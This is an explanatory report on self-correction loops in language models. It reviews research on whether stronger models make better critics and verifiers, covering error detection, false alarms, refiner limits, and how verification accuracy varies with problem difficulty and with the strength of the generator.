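# Using a stronger model as the critic in AI self-correction

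## What is a self-correction loop, and what is a stronger critic?

A self-correction loop is a way to get a better answer from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) without retraining it or giving it the right answer. One model drafts an answer, the same or another model reviews the draft, and a model then rewrites it using the review. Developers use these loops for mathematics, programming, planning and writing. Many AI agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, run the same cycle between actions.

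A single model can do all three jobs, but designers often give the reviewing to a more capable model. They believe that a model that is better at solving problems will also write criticism that improves the result more. This belief is the reasoning-ability assumption. Similarly, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Variation in Verification* that developers commonly use a strong frontier model to check answers, assuming that better solvers are also better checkers. The experiments relevant to this assumption use "critic", "verification" and "stronger" in several different senses.

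### The three roles

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, write the loop as three functions, one for each role. The generator G receives the task x and writes a first answer:

y0 = G(x)

The critic C reads the task together with that answer and writes feedback, pointing out errors and proposing repairs:

f = C(x, y0)

The refiner R receives the task, the draft and the feedback, and writes the revised answer:

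y1 = R(x, y0, f)

The generator, critic and refiner are never given the correct answer. The critic works from the same task description as the generator, so anything it adds must come from its own ability to find errors. The refiner is usually the generator with a different prompt. If one round is not enough, y1 goes back to the critic as the new draft.

This form of the loop goes back to two papers, both of which used one model for every role. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies according to written principles, then trained a model on the rewritten replies. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran the loop while the model was answering, with no training, for at most four rounds on tasks ranging from mathematics to inventing acronyms.

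*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example. The task is to count the positive whole numbers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20. The draft rewrites the condition as (x + 2)² < 16 and gives the answer 5. The critic checks the draft step by step. It accepts the first step, marks the second as wrong because the 20 has become a 16, and adds that the correct count is 2. The revision restores (x + 2)² < 20, which only x = 1 and x = 2 satisfy, and gives the answer 2.

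There, the critic located the faulty step, which is a reviewer's job, and gave the right answer, which is a solver's job. When the critic is the more capable model, the answer it gives can matter a good deal, because the refiner may only need to copy it.

### A critique and a verdict

When there is no answer key, Xi and colleagues divide the critic's work into judging whether an answer is flawed and writing feedback that helps repair it. Many experiments test only the judging. A model that does only this is a verifier. It reads a task and an answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It may write out long reasoning first, as Zhou and colleagues' verifiers do, but only the verdict affects what happens to the answer.

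A verdict can filter answers. In one experiment in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a generator made up to ten attempts at a problem, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem and kept the ones that the verifier accepted. No model rewrites an answer in either procedure. Filtering can't yield a correct answer if the generator never produces one, whereas a critique could in principle lead the refiner to an answer that the generator would not have reached alone.

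A judgement can also be a choice. In the second stage of their method, Bai and colleagues showed a separate feedback model two replies, asked which was less harmful, and used the choices as training data. Here, such a choice counts as a verdict because it includes no advice on how to improve either reply.

Written feedback has to contain more than a judgment of whether the output is correct. Madaan and colleagues prompted for feedback that was "actionable" and "specific", meaning that it should propose a concrete change and identify the words or lines to change. In one example, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to N with a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as the slow part and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2. The program gives the right sum, so a verifier that checked only the sum would have accepted it.

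They also tested less specific feedback. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of the programs in their test with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback like "make this more efficient", and 24.8% with none. The drop was much larger when the model had to rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. Its score fell from 43.2 with specific feedback to 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. So how much the content of a critique matters depends on the task.

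Experiments on verdicts therefore provide limited evidence about a model's critiques. A model is unlikely to write useful critiques if it cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. Even if it can, it may still blame the wrong step or propose a bad repair, and its verdict score would not measure those errors.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Researchers like verdicts because they can count them. Suppose that a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and that a verifier, without knowing which are which, sorts the answers like this:

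| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Of the 64 answers it accepts, 54 are correct, or 84%, compared with 60% before filtering. Lu and colleagues call this difference of about 24 percentage points verifier gain.

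Neither rate means much without the other. A verifier that rejects every answer catches all 40 errors but also raises 60 false alarms. One that accepts every answer raises no false alarms and catches no errors, yet it is right about 60 of the 100 answers, which could be mistaken for modest skill. Zhou and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the error detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted. The verifier in the table scores 82.5%, and the two that reject or accept everything each score 50%.

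In a self-correction loop, a missed error leaves a wrong answer unchanged, while a false alarm sends a correct answer to the refiner, which may make it wrong.

Both research groups treat an accepted answer as the "positive" result, which can confuse readers used to medical tests, where a positive result means that something is wrong. What Zhou and colleagues call the true negative rate is therefore the error detection rate. Lu and colleagues' false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts (25% in the example), and their false negative rate is the false alarm rate. The error detection and false alarm rates can both change when the same verifier checks a different model's answers.

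### Three meanings of "stronger"

In this report, the stronger of two models is the one that solves more of the relevant tasks when it works alone. Zhou and colleagues measure this directly by having every model in their study, including those that later serve as verifiers, attempt each problem 64 times. A model's score is the share of its attempts that are correct.

Other researchers use stand-ins for strength. Yang and colleagues use size, measured by the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). They compare Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion to 27 billion. In a third sense, a stronger model is one that has had reasoning training, which is extra training after the first general phase that gets a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Lu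 and colleagues list greater scale, further training and higher solving accuracy as ways for a model to become stronger.

The three usually rise together. When Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, larger models were generally more accurate. Base models are a common exception. They have been through only the first phase of training, and can do badly even when they are very large. Meta's Llama 3 base family, which includes a model with 70 billion parameters, scored poorly because base models are not adapted to the question-and-answer format. Further training doesn't change the number of parameters, but it changes a model's behaviour so much that the researchers count the versions before and after it as separate families.

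Solving accuracy also depends on the task. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 solved 92.9% of a set of maths word problems on its first attempt, compared with 64.1% for the older GPT-3.5. But when the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's first drafts scored 15.0% for coverage, compared with 28.0% for GPT-3.5 and 44.0% for ChatGPT. A designer who picks the top model from a general league table may therefore not get the strongest one for the task.

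Designers hope that a stronger critic will catch errors a weaker one misses, as happens in a small planning task from Yang and colleagues. A traveller wants 75 minutes with Ronald, who is free from 9:30 to 11:30, and 30 minutes with Nancy, who is in another district and free from 11:15 to 12:00. The draft books Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. The critic with 0.6 billion parameters detects only that the meeting with Ronald is too short. The critic with 32 billion also detects that the meeting with Nancy starts before she is available. A refiner that corrected only the first error could extend Ronald's meeting to 10:45, keep the 20 minutes of travel and book Nancy from 11:05, which is still ten minutes too early. If the critic points out both errors, the refiner can move Nancy's meeting to 11:15, which makes the plan work. A good refiner might have found the second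 error without the critic's help.

### Who reviews whom

When the critic and the generator are different models, "self-correction" describes the system rather than any single model. Together, the models produce and repair the answer, with no answer key or human reviewer to tell them whether it was wrong. Yang and colleagues still use the term "self-refinement" when the three stages use models of different sizes. Xi and colleagues prefer to describe the models as two players, and note that "self-correction" can also mean rewriting a draft without a critique, y1 = R(x, y0).

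*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that improve models through feedback in words. It sorts critique by its source, which can be the model itself, other models, or outside tools such as test runs and search engines. Tools can settle some questions that reading alone cannot, but they exist only for some tasks. Without them, the designer's main choice is which model reviews which.

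| Pairing | Example | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in every role | GPT-4 drafts, criticises and revises | Madaan and colleagues |
| A stronger critic | Vicuna-13B drafts, ChatGPT criticises and revises | Madaan and colleagues |
| A weaker critic | Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters drafts and revises, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion criticises | Yang and colleagues |
| A critic from another developer | A Llama model answers, a Qwen model gives a verdict | Lu and colleagues |

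A critic from another developer may be stronger than the generator, weaker, or about equal to it, so these types of pairing overlap. In their experiments, Lu and colleagues treat the base and further-trained versions of Llama 3 as two families, so some of their "cross-family" pairs come from one company.

The side experiment that paired Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT shows why it also matters which model is the refiner. Vicuna-13B, a small model fine-tuned on conversations from the web, solved 24.18% of the maths word problems alone. After ChatGPT criticised and rewrote its drafts, 40.5% of the problems were solved. Because ChatGPT did both jobs, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the criticism. A stronger model that rewrites an answer can simply solve the problem again, and when Madaan and colleagues gave ChatGPT the problems without Vicuna-13B's drafts, it solved 74.8%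 of them.

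## Why give the critic's role to the stronger model?

The argument for a stronger critic came from experiments in 2023 and early 2024. Researchers had found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning, and they wanted to know which step of self-correction caused the failures. Developers have since replaced all the models in those experiments, so the results are useful for understanding where the idea came from but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

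### Models that could not correct themselves

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. They ran this loop with and without an answer key. The key stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model revised only wrong answers. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

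| Share of answers correct | First answer | Revised, with the answer key | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key catches every wrong answer and never flags a right one, so the gap between the last two columns is roughly the accuracy a model loses by not knowing which of its answers are wrong. The commonsense questions are multiple choice, though, so a model that learns its choice was wrong can gain just by guessing again. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than the reverse. Different review prompts did not help GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2 either.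 Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

They also questioned a success reported by Madaan and colleagues, in which self-correction raised ChatGPT's score on the sentence-writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%. When the first prompt gave clearer instructions, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. So the earlier gain seems to have come from instructions that appeared only in the feedback prompt.

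Their explanation is that a well-prompted model's first answer is about the best it can do. A review by the same model adds no new information and may lead it to a worse answer. If that is right, a critic needs information that the generator lacks, which is a reason to use a different model. Using several copies of the same model as critics was not enough. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, they solved 83.0% of the maths problems using nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

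### Finding an error and repairing it

A model that fails to correct itself might be unable to find the error, or unable to fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each. Finding that step was not hard for people, since the human annotators, who labelled four of the five kinds of puzzle, agreed almost perfectly.

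Models found it much harder to locate the error. With its best prompting method, GPT-4 identified the step containing the error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases, compared with 24.7% for PaLM 2 and 14.8% for GPT-3.5. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a similar weakness in newer models, which can do well on maths problems but still fail to locate the first error in a student's solution.

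Tyen and colleagues tested repair by telling PaLM 2 which step was wrong. The model discarded that step, wrote a different one and continued from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the researchers picked the step at random. On the other four types of puzzle, the model corrected between 18% and 37% when given the true location, and between 5% and 22% when given a random one.

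Researchers concluded that finding errors was the main bottleneck in self-correction. This is much of the reason for using a stronger critic. If a weak model can repair errors that it can't find, a designer needs a better model only to find them.

Even with the true location of the error, though, most wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. Some right answers (up to 11%) became wrong, because a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. In simulations of less accurate error finders, the finder had to be right about 60–70% of the time on most puzzles before the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled, and GPT-4 was less accurate than that.

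### A stronger model explains the bug

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) used a stronger model as the critic in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* One model writes a short Python program, which is run against unit tests that check whether it gives the expected output for particular inputs. If the program fails, a feedback model reads the task, the program and the error message, and explains what went wrong. The first model then writes a repaired version.

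"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" first tested one model in both roles. Feedback is useful only if a loop that writes 20 programs beats 20 fresh attempts at the same task. For GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming problems that includes competition questions, the model's own feedback gave little or no advantage, depending on how the loop divided its programs between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh attempts. Two first drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh attempts.

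The researchers then replaced the weaker model's own feedback with a stronger model's. Code Llama, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, received explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. In every pairing and at every budget, the weaker model did better with the stronger model's feedback than with its own feedback or with fresh attempts. On the easier of the two problem sets, Code Llama gained more from GPT-4's feedback than from GPT-3.5's.

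The researchers had no model stronger than GPT-4, so they recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of its failed programs. Each program got two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation.

| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
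| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 repaired the code whether the feedback came from a person or from GPT-4 itself, so the difference in results comes from the feedback. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two human explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not just copying a solution. People sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

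This is the best early evidence for a stronger critic, but I think it is easy to overinterpret. Unit tests had already shown that each program was wrong, and often supplied an input on which it failed. The stronger model had to explain errors, but it never had to detect one or leave a correct program alone. The comparison was with the weaker model trying again, and did not include the strong-alone baseline, in which GPT-4 writes the program itself. The main count of attempts also left out the work of generating the feedback.

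### A stronger model gives only the verdict

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite division of labour, in which a stronger model decided which answers needed revision and a small model wrote both the critique and the new answer.

The small models were Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Google's Gemma with 7 billion. The researchers first trained each one to criticise and correct wrong answers. To get training examples, they showed the small model a wrong solution next to a correct one and asked it to explain the errors. They kept only the critiques that led the model to the right answer. After training, the model had to work without seeing a correct solution.

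Gemma solved 36.3% of the maths word problems at first. After revision, it scored 36.7% when a verifier trained from Gemma itself chose which answers to revise, 42.5% when GPT-4 chose, and 47.4% when an answer key did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the verifier limited self-correction more than the refiner did. However, this was true only after the refiner had been trained. An untrained Gemma, prompted to revise exactly the answers that the key marked wrong, reached only 37.7%, so it gained little even from perfect verdicts.

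Another of their experiments is awkward for the reasoning-ability assumption. It started from a version of Llama 2 that further training had brought to 42.7%:

| Verifier | Verifier's F1 score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from Llama 2 | 47.3 | 42.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5, majority of ten verdicts | 63.6 | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3% |
| Answer key | 100.0 | 51.4% |

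(The F1 score is a common summary of a classifier's accuracy. The paper's text gives 45.1% for GPT-4, not the 46.3% in its results table.)

Being stronger than the generator was not enough to make GPT-3.5 a useful verifier in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. It solved 75.9% of these problems, far more than Llama 2, and had a higher F1 score than the verifier trained from Llama 2. Yet using it as the verifier lowered the loop's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, probably because it sent many correct answers off for revision. The smaller verifier mostly left answers alone because the researchers had set its threshold for intervening to maximise accuracy on separate practice data, whereas GPT-3.5 had no such adjustment.

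### A critic that is specialised instead of stronger

If the generator lacks a good reviewer, a designer can also train one. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a critic with 220 million parameters and used it to review GPT-3.5, which they put at 175 billion. They made the training data by adding known errors to correct solutions, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. The critic learned to report errors in fixed phrases, such as that the operator in a particular equation is incorrect.

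With this small critic, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of maths word problems rose from 67.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.6% when it used its own feedback, following the method of Madaan and colleagues. The critic was not the better solver, since a model of the same type and size wrote the right equation for 34.1% of these problems, compared with 64.1% for GPT-3.5.

Paul and colleagues also compared the two models' feedback by checking how often it exactly matched the correct feedback. On maths problems, the small critic scored 69.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 63.5%. On artificial logic puzzles the scores were 95.5% and 34.5%, and on moral norms they were about level. Exact matching favours a model trained on the fixed phrases, so I would not treat the logic result as a measure of insight. The small critic also worked only on the task it was trained for.

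Tyen and colleagues got a weaker version of the same result. They trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate errors and tested it on a kind of puzzle it had not seen in training. The small model beat the large version on four of the five kinds when the large one judged each solution in one go, and on three of five when the large one used its best prompting method. Its accuracy was still well below the level needed for repair. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reported that small models became much better at judging solutions, including those of other models, after training in verification. Training them only to solve problems improved their judging slightly at most, and sometimes made it worse.

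### Solving and judging across 17 models

These exceptions could be oddities in an otherwise reliable pattern. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) looked for that pattern in *CRITICBENCH* by testing 17 models on about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, programming and simple algorithmic tasks. They measured how well each model solved the questions, judged the answers and corrected them.

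People can often spot an error without knowing the right answer, and those who can produce the right answer can normally recognise a wrong one. If models worked the same way, the better solver would also be at least a decent critic.

Models that were better at solving questions were generally better at judging answers. GPT-4 was the best at both, solving 74.3% of questions and scoring an F1 of 86.0 for identifying wrong answers, where random guessing scores 50.8. Below GPT-4, the two rankings matched less closely. Five models solved between 51% and 63% of the questions, and the best solver among them, GPT-3.5, came third as a judge. Microsoft's small Phi-2 solved 45.2%, slightly more than Vicuna-33B, but scored 25.8 for judging, compared with Vicuna's 51.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training on textbook-style material taught it to solve problems but not to criticise. They also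 found that a model could answer some questions correctly but misjudge someone else's answers to them.

How well a model critiques also depends on whose answers it is judging. Stronger models were better critics overall, and weak models' answers were easier to judge, possibly because their mistakes were more obvious. But some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged its own, or better. So the best overall critic may still be a poor choice to review its own answers, and even a weaker model can provide a useful second opinion.

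Models' ability to correct answers was less closely related to their ability to solve the questions. Of the answers they were given, 48.4% were already correct. After seeing a few worked examples, only four models raised that share. Three reached between 49.8% and 51.3%, and GPT-4 reached 70.0%. GPT-4 scored 74.3% when it answered the questions from scratch, which suggests that other models' wrong answers misled it when it was correcting them.

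### What a verifier can do in theory

There is also a mathematical argument for pairing a weak generator with a good verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts or rejects each new step of a solution, given the problem and the steps so far. If it rejects a step, the generator tries that step again.

A simple calculation shows why this is powerful. Suppose that a solution needs ten steps and that the generator gets each step right with a probability of only 0.1. Its chance of getting all ten right in one go is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now add a perfect verifier and allow up to 66 independent tries per step. The chance that at least one try is right is

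1 − 0.9^66 ≈ 0.999

and the chance of completing all ten steps is about 0.999^10, or 99%. The verifier contributes no ideas of its own. It only stops the generator from building on its mistakes.

Missed errors do much more harm than false alarms here. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, the generator needs a few more tries, and the chance of success falls only to about 98.6%. If it accepts 5% of wrong steps, each try has a 0.1 chance of producing a correct step that passes and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The accepted step is then right only 0.1/0.145 ≈ 69% of the time, and the chance of ten correct steps is about 2%. This is why Balcan and colleagues treat missed errors (which they call soundness errors) separately from false alarms (completeness errors), and show how a learning verifier can best trade off the two.

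Their result concerns a verifier that has to learn its job, and it depends on several conditions:

- At least one available generator must have some chance of producing a correct next step. It need not be the same generator at every step.
- It must be possible to judge each step from the problem and the steps before it, and the correct way of judging must be among the rules that the verifier is able to learn.
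- During training, an expert must point out the first wrong step in the solutions that the generator and verifier produce together. A small set of correct solutions for each problem can replace the expert if it covers what counts as correct.

The training condition matters because the verifier's verdicts change what the generator writes next. If the verifier learns only from a fixed record of a generator working with an expert, that record may not include the errors that the verifier's own verdicts lead to. The paper proves that this can make the verifier miss errors much more often for the same amount of training data.

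The theorem requires the verifier to be accurate on the generator's own steps, but not to be better than the generator at solving problems. False alarms do little harm in the theorem because the generator can try again and have the new step checked. A self-correction loop that stops after one revision lacks this protection, as the harm GPT-3.5 did as Llama 2's critic suggests.

### The assumption as three links

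A model that solves problems better will improve the result more as the critic only if it finds more errors and writes usable critiques of them. The refiner must also be able to act on those critiques.

The success rates of the steps in a self-correction loop multiply. If a critic catches 80% of wrong answers, 70% of its critiques of those answers are usable, and the refiner succeeds with 60% of the usable ones, the loop repairs 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34% of the wrong answers. The net gain is smaller if the loop also spoils some correct answers. A stronger critic might raise the first two rates, but the third depends largely on the refiner.

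None of the experiments above tested the whole chain with a stronger critic and a weaker refiner:

| Experiment | What identified the error | What wrote the critique | What revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues, repair test | Labels prepared in advance | Nothing (location only) | PaLM 2 |
| Olausson and colleagues | Unit tests | A stronger model | The weaker model |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 | The small model | The small model |
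| Paul and colleagues | A small trained critic | The same critic | GPT-3.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | Each model in turn | The same model | The same model |

Early studies suggest that stronger models are generally better at finding errors, with large exceptions. GPT-4 did far better than weaker models wherever researchers tested it. But the results for Phi-2 and the small trained critics show that a model can be better at solving problems than at judging answers, or the reverse, and training seems to matter at least as much as solving ability. These studies also compared models that differed in many ways at once, so they can't show that better reasoning made GPT-4 a better judge.

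There is less evidence on usable critiques. Most of it comes from the programming experiment, where a stronger model's explanations clearly helped and human explanations helped GPT-4 even more. In that experiment, unit tests had already detected the errors. Lin and colleagues scored only verdicts, so we can learn little from their results about the critiques behind them.

Weak models acting as refiners could often use good information, but far from always. Paul and colleagues examined the failures in their maths task by hand and found cases where the critic was right but the generator still wrote a wrong equation. On the logic puzzles, their critic raised GPT-3.5's share of correct reasoning steps by 6.8 percentage points, but its share of correct conclusions by only 1.5. A refiner can also follow feedback too readily. One that had learned to revise with a perfect critic did worse when a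 quarter of the feedback was random than it did with the ordinary trained critic, because it had learned to rely on the feedback being good.

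## Does a model that solves problems better also find errors better?

On average, models that solve problems better also find errors better, but the advantage shrinks on very hard problems, and even a capable verifier can miss most of a strong generator's errors. Much of the evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on the same problems.

### How the experiment measured ability and difficulty

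The problems came from 12 public test sets. Of these problems, 2,347 were in mathematics, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions, 1,196 were multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 required reasoning about a text or a scientific question. Of the 15 models, 14 were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

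A model's ability is its solve rate, the share of its 64 attempts per problem that were correct. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the average solve rate of the 15 models on that problem:

d(x) = (p1(x) + p2(x) + … + p15(x)) / 15

A high d means an easy problem. If d is 0.8, the models solved the problem in 80% of their attempts on average. The scale depends on which models were tested, so a problem that was hard for these 15 may be easy for newer ones.

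Every verifier then judged eight answers per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where the generator had produced enough of both. The researchers scored only the verdicts, on questions with definite answers, so the results are much weaker evidence about critiques of an essay or a plan.

### Ability helps most on problems of medium difficulty

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were clearly better verifiers. Balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability in mathematics and college subjects, and less linearly in language reasoning.

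Studies that measure strength by model size agree. *CriticEval* (2024) found that critique ability rose with the number of parameters in every model series it covered. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found the same within families of models that handle both images and text, and models below about 30 billion parameters mostly did poorly. An earlier paper, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that small and medium-sized models did little better than guessing. The largest version of PaLM 2 did better on maths and general questions, but judged only 54.1% of code answers correctly.

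However, the straight line hides large differences between easy and hard problems. Zhou and colleagues split the problems by difficulty and found a different pattern in each range:

| Difficulty | How balanced accuracy changed as the verifier's ability rose |
|---|---|
| Hard (d from 0.1 to 0.3) | In mathematics it levelled off at about 0.65 after some early gains. In the other two fields it barely changed. |
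| Medium (d from 0.4 to 0.5) | It rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| Easy (d from 0.8 to 0.9) | It rose steadily until the verifier could solve about 90% of the problems, then much faster. |

The levelling off is visible on maths problems with d between 0.2 and 0.3, where Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. The researchers think even the best solver in the study was not good enough at these problems to judge answers to them reliably. If so, the plateau reflects the limits of the models they tested, and a much stronger model would do better.

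Even at medium difficulty, a model that solves far more problems can be only slightly better at judging solutions. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium maths problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, while a model that solved about 50% reached about 0.7. The correlation is strong because the models' results lie close to a line, but the line is not steep.

On the easiest problems, a model's solve rate is not a useful guide to how well it finds errors. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the maths problems with d above 0.9, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. The researchers suggest that a model can know how to solve a problem and still overlook a subtle mistake in someone else's solution. General ability may also still matter, but these problems may be too easy to show which model has more of it. Either way, a designer can't choose between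 two verifiers by checking that both can do the task.

### Verifiers often solve the problem themselves

Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems. When the researchers sorted problems into four groups by difficulty, this false alarm rate rose steadily from the easiest group to the hardest in all three fields. The error detection rate showed no consistent trend.

The verifiers' explanations suggest why. A verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the one in the given solution, rather than only inspecting that solution. If its own answer is wrong, it can reject a correct solution.

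This happened with a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same colour, and either of those will do, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o insisted that Bob had to return the exact ball that Alice had moved, gave the answer as 1/5, and rejected the correct solution. (Even on its own reading, one ball out of six would give 1/6.)

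To see how common this was, the researchers had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, search GPT-4o's explanations for cases in which GPT-4o had made a mistake in a solution or claim of its own. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found such a mistake in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms. By this count, solving in order to check accounts for a large minority of the false alarms. The count depends on GPT-4.1-mini's labels and covers only one verifier.

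A simple calculation shows why this way of checking would raise false alarms more than missed errors. Suppose that a verifier solves the problem without being influenced by the given answer, and accepts that answer only if it matches its own. Let s be the chance that the verifier's own answer is right, and let c be the chance that a wrong answer of its own matches the generator's wrong answer. Then:

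false alarm rate = 1 − s

error detection rate = 1 − (1 − s)c

If a problem has many possible wrong answers, two wrong answers seldom agree, so c is small. The verifier can then reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. With c = 0.1, a fall in s from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the error detection rate only from 99% to 93%, but it raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 70%.

A verifier of this kind can do worse than random verdicts when a question has few possible answers. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option about half the time, so the verifier catches only half the errors. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random verdicts. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why verifiers scored below 0.5 on the hardest language-reasoning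 questions, some of which had three options. The effect is much weaker for the college questions, which have ten options, because the same calculation gives about 0.44.

Checking by solving also fails when the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator. Luo and colleagues saw signs of this when they had PaLM 2 models of five sizes each judge its own answers. Larger models judged more accurately on maths word problems, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, models of every size did about as well as guessing.

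The researchers hypothesize that wrong maths answers mostly come from slips in reasoning or calculation, which a second look can reveal, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA mostly come from misconceptions that the model picked up in training and that also affect its judgement. This explanation applies only to models judging their own answers. When PaLM 2 models of different sizes judged the same set of selected answers, the largest did better than the smaller ones on TruthfulQA too. A stronger critic that doesn't share a misconception may therefore still help with it.

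### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

The share of errors a verifier caught depended at least as much on the generator as on the verifier. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same general drop appeared in all three fields and for nearly every verifier.

This was not because the stronger generators failed only on harder problems, since Zhou and colleagues measured error detection on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per generator from each problem. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared habits may account for part of that particular drop. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. If the key marks a correct answer wrong, a verifier that accepts the answer appears to miss an error, and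 such cases would make up a larger share of a strong generator's few "errors".

The researchers' main explanation is that weak models make obvious mistakes. One problem was to find the probability that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case among the even sums, got a probability of 1, and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. A reader can see the contradiction without working out the correct answer (13/18), and the verifier rejected the solution.

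Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. To test this at scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. Better generators had one of these faults in a smaller share of their wrong answers.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reported a related result for seven models, three small and four described as frontier. It measured how well a model's justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. More accurate models did not score higher, and where stronger models scored lower, the drop came mainly from their wrong answers.

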